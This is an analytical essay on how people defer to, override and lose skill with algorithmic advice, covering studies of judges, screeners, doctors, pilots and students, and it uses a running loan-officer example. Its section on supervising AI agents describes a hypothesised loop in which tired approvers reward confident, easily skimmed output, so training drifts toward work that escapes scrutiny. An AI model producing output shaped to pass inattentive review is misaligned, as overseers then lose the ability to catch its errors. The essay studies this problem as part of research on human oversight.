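Logg, Minson and Moore found the reverse in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. They asked people to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then showed them advice. People moved further towards the same advice if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than other people. On average, they moved about 45% of the way from their first estimate to the algorithm's. In one comparison, professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did and were less accurate as a result.

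Whether people have seen an algorithm fail may partly explain why some studies find aversion and others find appreciation. Logg and colleagues found appreciation among people who had not watched the algorithm fail, while Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion among people who had. Nourani and colleagues, in a study included in Romeo and Conti's review, varied the order in which people saw a system's strengths and weaknesses. Those who saw its strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. A loan officer's attitude to a score might therefore depend a good deal on whether it happened to fail in her first month.

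People's stated opinions of algorithms are also an unreliable guide to how they use them. In another study in the review, by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice lower in quality when it appeared to come from AI, but relied on it anyway. If loan officers said in a survey that they distrusted their bank's model, that would therefore be weak evidence that they resist it.

### Why the results differ

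Some of the disagreement comes from who took part. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed research on systems that explain their recommendations and counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, though their breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. Five of the studies that found bias used online workers, who judged matters such as whether a criminal would reoffend and had no stake in the answer. All four studies that found no bias tested professionals on tasks that matched their work. Three studies did find bias among professionals doing realistic tasks, but their evidence was much weaker.

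Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that many participants had no incentive to review the recommendations properly. That is probably part of the explanation, but the professionals differed from the online workers in both knowledge and motivation, so the comparison cannot separate the two. In Shaw and Nave's study, payment did not eliminate the effect of bad advice, and the radiologists who accepted wrong mammogram ratings were specialists doing familiar work. A stake in the outcome can even make people more deferential if they expect to be blamed for an exception that goes wrong. Romeo and Conti consider professional experience the most important protection against automation bias. Most of the results fit that view, though they also show that experience protects people only partially.

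Checking takes more effort in some tasks than in others. A cadet could compare a tail with a picture in a few seconds, but a pathologist would have to count cells to verify a prediction exactly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. In the baker's case, it takes half a day to question the score but only a signature to accept it.

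Deference also depends on whether people form their own view before they see the advice. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw the AI's suggestion first were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. The cadets and pathologists all gave an answer before seeing any advice, which may be one reason their error rates were fairly low. But in a medical study by Cabitza and colleagues, some doctors who answered first then clung to their diagnosis. Showing the AI's advice first improved accuracy overall, though it also made wrong advice more influential.

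People defer more to some advice than to other advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked participants to decide whether to end teachers' contracts. Participants were more inclined to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when the name was Dutch. An average rate of deference can hide this selective agreement, and it doesn't show whether departures from a model improve decisions. An organisation whose staff depart from the model fairly often could conclude that they are thinking independently, when they are accepting whatever fits their prejudices.

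### What would show that people had stopped inquiring

A person can be right to follow advice every time if the advice is good. Suppose an officer working alone would decide 80 files in 100 correctly, the score is right on 90, and their mistakes are independent. If she always follows the score, she will get 18 percent of files right that she would have got wrong alone (0.2 × 0.9), and 8 percent wrong that she would have got right (0.8 × 0.1). Her accuracy rises by ten percentage points, even though her rate of automation bias is the highest possible.

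If she has also stopped visiting bakeries, the score has displaced her inquiry too. The bank may not mind if the visits were rarely useful. But the experiments on deference provide little evidence on whether this happens, because nearly all of them gave participants the relevant facts on screen, with nothing to go out and discover. Asking people to answer before they see the advice also makes them look at the case, whereas in an office people may see the score as soon as they open the file. Every file in the admissions experiment had a score, so nobody can tell whether the score made officers read the essays less carefully.

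A few studies record what information people look up. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. They compared the information each person consulted with the information needed to verify a diagnosis. Participants generally checked too little, and those who accepted a false diagnosis tended to check especially poorly. In a hiring study by Kupfer and colleagues, included in Romeo and Conti's review, people who examined an AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Knowing that the AI could make errors led people to check more, but emphasising their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect.

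Even records of what people looked at can mislead, since the drivers in the Volvo experiment were watching the object they hit. Time spent on a file can also mislead, because an officer can spend twenty minutes looking for reasons to agree with the score. It would be more informative to know whether people still recognise what they don't know, because that is usually what prompts them to ask a question. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports in its title that this willingness falls even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. If the same happens in lending, an officer with a score may be less likely to admit that she doesn't know why the baker's income fell.

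A bank could test for crowding out by hiding the score from a random half of its officers and giving all of them some test files in which the decisive fact, such as a street closure, is available only to someone who asks. It would then count how often each group finds the fact. If officers without a score found it in 60 percent of these files and officers with a score in 45 percent, the bank would need about 170 test files in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and more if each officer handled several. Using real files would take much longer. If one in 20 depended on such a fact, the bank would need about 3,400 files in each group, and it would often not learn which facts its officers had missed.

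The bank should also include ordinary files with nothing to find. An officer who uses the score to skip pointless visits to clearly sound or clearly failing firms might make fewer inquiries than before and still discover every street closure. If she cut her inquiries equally for files with and without something to find, she would be saving time at the expense of applicants like the baker.

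## Whether people who overrule a model know something it does not

A loan officer who has confirmed the dates of the roadworks will want to lend to the baker whatever the model's score. People who favour decision support rely on cases like this. They expect a person and a model to make different mistakes, so the two together do better than either alone.

A person who makes different mistakes from a model can improve on its decisions only if she knows which of her disagreements to act on. Suppose a model decides 85 of 100 loan files correctly. An officer working alone decides 75 correctly, including 9 of the 15 that the model gets wrong. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would get 94 right. But the officer and the model disagree on 28 files, and she is right on only 9 of those. If she overrules the model every time they disagree, she gets 75 right, the same as she would alone.

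### When an override pays

For yes-or-no decisions, the effect of overrides on accuracy depends on two quantities. Let *f* be the share of all cases in which a person overrides the model, and *q* the share of those overrides in which the model was wrong. Overriding a wrong answer corrects it, which happens in a share *f* × *q* of all cases. Overriding a right answer introduces an error, which happens in a share *f* × (1 − *q*). Accuracy therefore changes by the difference, *f* × (2*q* − 1).

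The table applies this to 1,000 cases, of which people override 100.

| Overrides in which the model was wrong | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes introduced | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 80 | −6 points |
| 40% | 40 | 60 | −2 points |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | None |
| 70% | 70 | 30 | +4 points |

Overrides help only if the model was wrong in more than half of them. The model in the example is wrong on 15 percent of all files, so the officer has to pick out files on which it is more than three times as likely as usual to be wrong. With a model that is right 95 percent of the time, she would need files on which it is more than ten times as likely as usual to be wrong. Few hunches would meet that standard, though Meehl's broken leg easily does.

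The threshold moves if one kind of mistake costs more than the other. Suppose a bank earns $5,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $50,000 on one that defaults. Overruling a refusal then pays only if the borrower's chance of repaying is above about 91 percent, while overruling an approval pays if the chance of default is above about 9 percent.

### Call screeners with a faulty score

Some of the best evidence in favour of overrides comes from a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county gave its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which calls to investigate. If the part of the score that predicted a child's removal from home reached 18, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. The county later discovered that the system had been reading some entries in families' records as zero, so workers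 had sometimes seen the wrong score.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen, using records of 11,802 cases from 2015 to 2017. The workers clearly used the tool. They investigated about 45 percent of calls both before and after it arrived, but their choice of calls changed. Among calls that a correct score would have flagged for mandatory investigation, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

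The workers didn't follow the displayed score blindly. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30 percent of the rest. Social workers then visited the families and offered services to more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. Without these visits, the study would have shown only that the workers agreed with a corrected version of the same score.

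Workers were worse at resisting false alarms. They investigated 66 percent of all calls labelled mandatory on the screen, and still investigated 57 percent of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

The workers' knowledge was fairly ordinary. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, where the entries the program misread were still correct. They were therefore catching a fault by using data the model was supposed to have, which is easier than noticing something that no database contains. The study also had no random assignment, and most of the displayed scores were close to the correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not tell whether showing workers the inputs behind each score would have exposed the fault or discouraged them from opening the records.

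Later research in the same county also favours the workers. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and colleagues in which the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The workers' decisions narrowed the gap to 9 percent.

### Bail judges who beat the formula, and those who don't

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did much worse. Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. In each case, a points formula scored the defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode the formula in 18 percent of cases. They jailed 12 percent of the people it recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

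Such an override need not reflect a different view of the defendant, because a judge may simply want to release more people than the formula's designers did. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the formula at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 83 of 100 defendants, they estimated how many of the 83 with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. They estimated the missing outcomes for jailed defendants by extrapolating from judges who released nearly everyone at a given level of risk. As in the New York study, this method relies on cases being assigned to judges largely at random.

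At the same release rates, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Nine in ten judges did worse than the formula when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent of judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

The other 10 percent of judges beat the formula. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar politics and years of experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed in how they used facts that the formula ignored. Angelova and colleagues trained a second model to predict judges' decisions from the data the formula used. The weaker judges did worse than this model of their own behaviour, as the clinicians in Goldberg's study had, but the better judges outperformed it, which suggests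 that they had good reasons for departing from their usual pattern.

In a survey, the better judges gave more weight than the weaker ones to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to jail other defendants with low scores.

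This is weak evidence about what people can find out by investigating. The judges usually decided from a printed report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The facts that the better judges used well mostly came from a few lines in that report, such as a note about mental illness.

Courts also can't easily use the study to reserve discretion for the judges who exercise it well. Angelova and colleagues had an average of about 600 cases per judge, which was enough to estimate what share of judges beat the formula but not to reliably identify which judges did.

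Public scrutiny does not seem to improve judges' decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow algorithmic recommendations to detain just before the vote. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behaviour.

### Managers who hire against a test

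Hiring managers can interview applicants, so they might have better private information than bail judges. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service work similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whomever they preferred. After firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25 percent longer. The typical worker in these jobs leaves after 99 days, some of them spent in paid training, so longer stays are valuable to the firms.

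To measure how often managers went against the test, Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired one applicant over another with a better colour. They then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. If ten green and ten yellow applicants compete for five jobs, and a manager hires four greens and one yellow, she has chosen that yellow over six greens, which makes six exceptions. Hiring five yellows over all ten greens would have made 50, so her exception rate is 12 percent. The average rate in the study was 22 percent.

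Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If they had made exceptions only when an interview revealed something useful, their hires should have been better than those of managers who made fewer. At the firms that also recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive people. They conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken. This finding concerns managers' average results, and some of the exceptions may well have been good ones.

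The data don't include job offers, so if every green applicant turned down a manager's offer, she would look as though she had preferred the yellows. Hoffman and colleagues tried to allow for this, but managers' discretion did not vary at random, so some doubt remains.

Research on doctors is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which differences between patients did not justify most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat, and many doctors did no better than chance. But in a 2022 study, doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other people to follow guidelines about medication. Doctors have good reason to want the best treatment for themselves and their families, so they may know when the guidelines don't apply, but they may also be overconfident.

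### Overrides that serve another aim

The override formula assumes that the person has the same goal the model was designed to serve. That was reasonable for the bail judges, since the law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, but sentencing judges may have several goals at once.

Virginia gave judges risk scores to use in felony sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores brought no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. The scores did influence sentences, but judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. In a 2019 version of the study, they also reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

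One systematic departure from the algorithm was judges' leniency towards young defendants with high scores. If the only aim is to prevent crime, this looks like a mistake. But a judge may believe that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing, or that prison would do him more harm. Either belief could be true even if the algorithm correctly predicts that he will reoffend.

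Overrides can also serve aims that courts would not defend. Albright (2023) studied Kentucky, where a reform made lenient bail the recommended default for defendants below a certain level of risk. Judges overrode this recommendation more often for Black defendants, which widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. A court that only counted overrides would not distinguish these decisions from those that showed mercy to young defendants.

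### Mistakes that people leave alone

People sometimes fail to correct a model even when they need no private information to do so. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise that had already received 5 out of 10. The teachers also saw a list of which of the student's five answers were right. The work deserved 8 according to the list in some versions and 2 in others. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI system had.

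When the work deserved an 8, the teachers' marks were off by an average of 1.4 points if the 5 was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 points if it was labelled as the AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the error was 22 percent larger with the AI label. When the work deserved a 2, the teachers' marks were off by almost 2 points, and the label made no clear difference.

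The original mark was three points out, and teachers left roughly half of that error or more uncorrected, whether the mark was attributed to an AI or a human. The AI label therefore explains only a small part of their failure to correct it. Goulas and colleagues' explanation, that teachers let harsh marks stand because they credited a strict AI with more ability, is doubtful. The teachers answered the questions about ability after they had graded, and on average they rated the human grader's ability higher.

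In other settings, people are more inclined to correct harsh mistakes than lenient ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research in Maryland, where human error had made some sentencing recommendations wrong. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too severe, but were more likely to follow ones that were too light for violent offences.

People who monitor a model would do the most good by intervening when its advice is worst. But in an online experiment by Sele and Chugunova, which Lee and colleagues cite, participants were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. This may be because recognising a very bad forecast takes much of the same knowledge as making a good one.

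Some of the Greek teachers' comments concerned a different sort of correction. One teacher asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat the year. A teacher who raised that child's mark to prevent the marriage would knowingly make the mark less accurate.

### Whether the pair beats its better half

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and the combination showed more promise in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing a text.

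Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended a good deal on which was stronger. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. People who are good at a task are probably also good at telling when the AI is wrong.

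People who are skilled at a task may still be bad at combining their own judgement with a model's. In an experiment first reported in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists AI predictions, contextual information about the patient, or both. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

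Treating related evidence as independent can make a doctor much too confident. Suppose she thinks a disease is as likely as not before she looks at a scan. A shadow on the scan raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. The AI, working from the same scan, also gives 75 percent. If the two readings were independent, the odds would rise to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, its estimate adds no new information, and the chance is still 75 percent.

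There is less evidence about newer systems. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared ways of checking whether the results of social-science studies can be reproduced. Teams with AI assistance did no better than teams without it, and teams led by the AI did worse. Companies have released stronger models since. If the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found still holds, adding a person will reduce accuracy in more decisions as models improve.

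*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, August 2026) reports an online experiment in which people checked facts with the help of AI predictions. Like the radiologists, participants responded too little to the predictions, largely because they overestimated how precise their own information was. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. This drop in effort is fairly direct evidence of crowding out, though checking facts online is very different from visiting borrowers.

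Based on the radiology study, Agarwal and colleagues recommended giving most cases either to a person or to the AI, and few to a person with AI assistance. Suppose that, of the 100 loan files in the opening example, 80 are ordinary and 20 are odd. The model gets 76 of the ordinary files and 9 of the odd ones right, while the officer gets 62 and 13 right. If the bank gives the ordinary files to the model and the odd ones to the officer, together they get 89 right, compared with 85 for the model alone.

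It is hard to decide which files are odd. The bank's program will treat the baker's file as ordinary because the form has no field for street closures. If the program sorts the files, it will probably keep hers and refuse the loan. The bank would need another way to identify her case, such as letting applicants explain a sudden fall in income.

### What marks a useful override

Private information alone does not make a person's overrides useful. The hiring managers had met the applicants, and the weaker bail judges had read the same reports as the better ones. The hotline workers and the better judges had facts that bore directly on the outcome. They also seem to have been less swayed by irrelevant facts, such as a shocking case heard earlier in the day.

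A bank could find out which of its overrides help by having officers write down their reasons before they lend. Suppose its score predicts that 20 percent of rejected applicants would default. Officers overrule the score for 100 of these applicants because they have verified a fact it leaves out, such as roadworks, and 6 of them default. They overrule it for another 100 because the owner made a good impression, and 19 default. At the profits and losses assumed earlier, lending pays only if fewer than about 9 percent default. The bank should therefore keep making exceptions for verified facts and stop making them for good impressions.

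With 100 loans of each kind, a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. Grouping overrides by reason also lets the bank pool the results of many officers, when it might never have enough cases to judge any one officer. If the same reason keeps recurring and proving right, the bank can add it to the score.

Officers may write "roadworks" when their real reason is that they liked the owner, so someone would have to check a sample of the reasons. The comparison also works only for loans that the bank makes. When an officer overrules an approval, the bank can't see whether the loan would have been repaid, so her exceptions could be as bad as those of the weaker judges. None of these field studies tested whether asking for reasons improves overrides, so a bank that tried it should leave some branches unchanged for comparison.

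Workers' experience may matter as much as procedure in catching a model's mistakes. Allegheny County's hotline workers had learned to read family records before they had a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues thought this might help explain why they caught its mistakes. The researchers did not know whether workers who joined after the county introduced the tool would do the same.

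## Whether reliance wears away the ability to judge

Practice at reading family records may have helped Allegheny County's hotline workers catch a faulty risk score. If so, a tool that does most of that reading for them could eventually leave the county with workers who can't catch its errors. Researchers can detect this loss of skill only by taking the tool away.

### The irony of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), by a psychologist who studied industrial plants, is the classic account of how automation erodes skill. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails, which is when the job is hardest.

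Bainbridge argued that when operators only watch an automated process, they lose the skill they need to take over in an emergency. A practised operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only watched for a few years may be a novice again. People also recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting and seeing what happens. Operators who ran a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for its current state, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that.

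Suppose a loan officer decides 500 applications a year, of which 25 are unusual. The bank then uses a score to decide 450 of the ordinary ones. She has lost 90 percent of her practice, and half of her remaining applications are unusual instead of one in 20. She may also find it harder to see what is unusual about them, because she sees so few ordinary ones to compare them with.

Bainbridge also wrote, citing experiments on vigilance, that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when watching a display on which little happens. Rest can restore attention but not a lost skill, and much of the later evidence doesn't distinguish lapses in attention from loss of skill.

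Bainbridge's paper, *Ironies of Automation*, contains little data. A later article by Strauch, which borrows the title, credits her with predicting problems that went on to cause accidents. But an accident in which one crew coped badly doesn't show how often a crew with more practice would have coped well.

### Colonoscopies in Poland

Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI, and that study was about these systems.

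Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

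A fall this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the AI may not be the cause, because the centres also became busier. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), raised this heavier workload as a possible explanation. Doctors in a hurry might find fewer adenomas without losing any skill. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera.

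The patients differed too. More of them were men, who tend to have more adenomas, but their median age was three years lower, and younger people have fewer. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

Another reason for doubt is that in the three months after the AI arrived, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 percent of the examinations they did with its help, compared with 28.4 percent before it arrived. AI has raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points in randomised trials, so if the doctors had only become worse at working alone, their rate with AI should have been above 28.4 percent. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would have lowered the rates both with and without AI. So would a general loss of care, if this AI system was not much help.

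Even if the AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI, which would be closer to crowding out their judgement than to wearing away their ability to judge.

### A trial that took the AI away

A Norwegian trial came closer to testing whether reliance on AI erodes judgement. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp, or growth, at least 5 millimetres across.

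| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and found neither group detectably better or worse afterwards than before.

This is reassuring, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28 to roughly 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had about 17 months between the first and last phases to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss. A comparison group that never used AI would have shown how much doctors like them improved through practice alone.

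Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm might fade once doctors stop using AI, which is easier to explain if AI affects their attention rather than their skill.

### Pilots

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer than doctors have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the plane by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation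 was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports less reassuring results for manual flying. When 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator, the long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, were less accurate than the short-haul pilots.

Both results fit Bainbridge's view that unused skills fade. But neither study followed the same pilots over time, and long-haul pilots get little landing practice partly because their flights are long, regardless of automation. For loan officers, the findings about thinking are more worrying than those about manual control, because lending involves no manual skill that might survive without practice.

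### Help designed for speed

The kind of help an AI gives may matter as much as the amount. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers, or both. In a later summary of his research, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola reports that people came to rely more on help designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers. This reliance made them worse at noticing even obvious errors when the system later gave wrong guidance.

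Experiments that test deference only once can't show an effect that builds up over time. But Spatola's participants still had the chatbot when they missed the errors, so they may have stopped checking without losing the ability to.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues tested how students performed after losing access to a chatbot. Nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave teacher-designed hints, or with no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 48 percent and the version with hints by 127 percent. In a later exam without any help, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without one, while students who had received hints scored about the same as those who had practised without a chatbot.

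The researchers assigned the help at random and then removed it, so this experiment is stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy studies. Because the students were still learning, it shows that direct answers can stop people from acquiring a skill, but not that experts lose skills they already have.

### The loss of apprenticeship

An organisation can lose the ability to judge even if none of its experts do. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. In many professions, juniors learn on simple cases, which are also the easiest to automate.

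Suppose a bank receives 2,000 simple loan applications a year, and a junior officer must work through 1,000 of them before she can review difficult ones. The bank can then train two reviewers a year. If it starts using a score to decide nine in ten of the simple applications, the remaining 200 are enough to train one reviewer every five years. A bank with ten reviewers who each stay for 20 years needs a new one every two years, so it will gradually run short of reviewers. The scheme will look like a success for some years, because the reviewers who trained before it began will still be there to catch the score's mistakes.

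Each bank also has a reason to leave the training to others, because a bank that pays juniors to work through files a program could decide may lose them to a competitor once they are good at it.

Some evidence suggests that AI assistance slows learning at work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers, mostly junior, complete tasks using a software library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without. Some who did well with the assistant had asked it for explanations as well as code. The experiment covered a single short session, so it can't show whether people who learn this way become worse reviewers ten years later.

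### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent carries out many steps on its own, such as editing files or making payments, and may ask its user to approve some of them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to the people who supervise agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because extended use of these systems wears down the attention, critical thinking and expertise that supervision requires.

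The paper reports no new experiment, and the research it cites supports some parts of its argument much better than others. There is reasonable evidence that people supervise agents badly. Users who face repeated approval requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. In one study, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests.

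The evidence that supervision causes a lasting loss of ability is thinner, and consists largely of people's own reports and studies of other kinds of automation. Mitchell and colleagues also cite measurements of reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but this could simply mean that the model was doing some of the work. Careless approval may also be temporary, since a programmer who approves everything at five in the afternoon may review code well the next morning.

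Mitchell and colleagues then infer a feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's reactions to their output. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Supervisors will then check even less. This can happen without any developer intending it, once approval becomes a poor measure of whether someone has scrutinised the work.

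This loop is plausible, but the paper presents it only as a possibility and doesn't measure it. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers are moving towards training models on feedback from other models. They take this as a sign that human feedback can't be relied on to correct mistakes, but the shift would also weaken the loop, since tired supervisors would have less influence on training.

Two of their many proposed remedies address skill directly. Supervisors would regularly do the underlying task without AI, much as Bainbridge wanted operators to control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Organisations would also plant errors in an agent's output and see whether the supervisor catches them. Bainbridge, however, warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. Organisations might reduce that problem by telling supervisors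 afterwards which errors they planted.

### Skills that nobody misses, and skills that grow

Losing a skill does not always matter. A loan officer who can no longer add up a page of figures by hand can make equally good decisions with a calculator. A skill still matters if the tool that replaces it may be unavailable, if a person has to recognise the tool's mistakes, or if the remaining work depends on the skill. Colonoscopy meets the last condition, because an AI system can mark only what the camera shows, and the doctor has to steer the camera.

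Reliance can also shift skill from one task to another. If a score saves an officer ten hours a week and she spends them visiting businesses, she may become worse at reading accounts and better at asking owners about them. Whether this happens depends largely on what her manager does with the ten hours. A study that tested only how well she reads accounts would find only the decline.

Feedback from a system can also teach. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues (2026), in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall over three years. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster after the AI was introduced, while weaker ones showed no significant change. As in the Norwegian trial, the doctors had a long time in which they could have improved without AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an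 initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 and found that the quality of play improved markedly after programs began to beat the best humans. But Go players study with a program between games and then have to choose every move themselves, and they can find out within seconds how the program rates a move. A loan officer who reads an algorithm's score before opening the file doesn't get that practice in deciding alone or that quick feedback.

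### Why most trials cannot settle the matter

Most trials of decision support were not designed to detect these changes. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using an algorithm.

They propose measuring four effects. Suppose a bank has four groups of loan officers, and tests them all after a year.

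| For the past year | On the day of the test | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No score | No score | 75% |
| No score | Score | 85% |
| Score | Score | 82% |
| Score | No score | 70% |

The immediate effect is the change when people who have never had the score first get it, here a gain of 10 percentage points (85 − 75). The habituation effect is the change after a year of use among people who still have the score, here a loss of 3 points (82 − 85). Together they make up the global effect, a gain of 7 points, which is what the bank gets from introducing the score. The skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost the score and people who never had it, here a loss of 5 points (70 − 75). This loss looks like erosion but may have another cause.

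In this example, the bank makes better decisions with the score, even though its officers have become worse at deciding without it. The score would look like a success in a trial that measured only the global effect.

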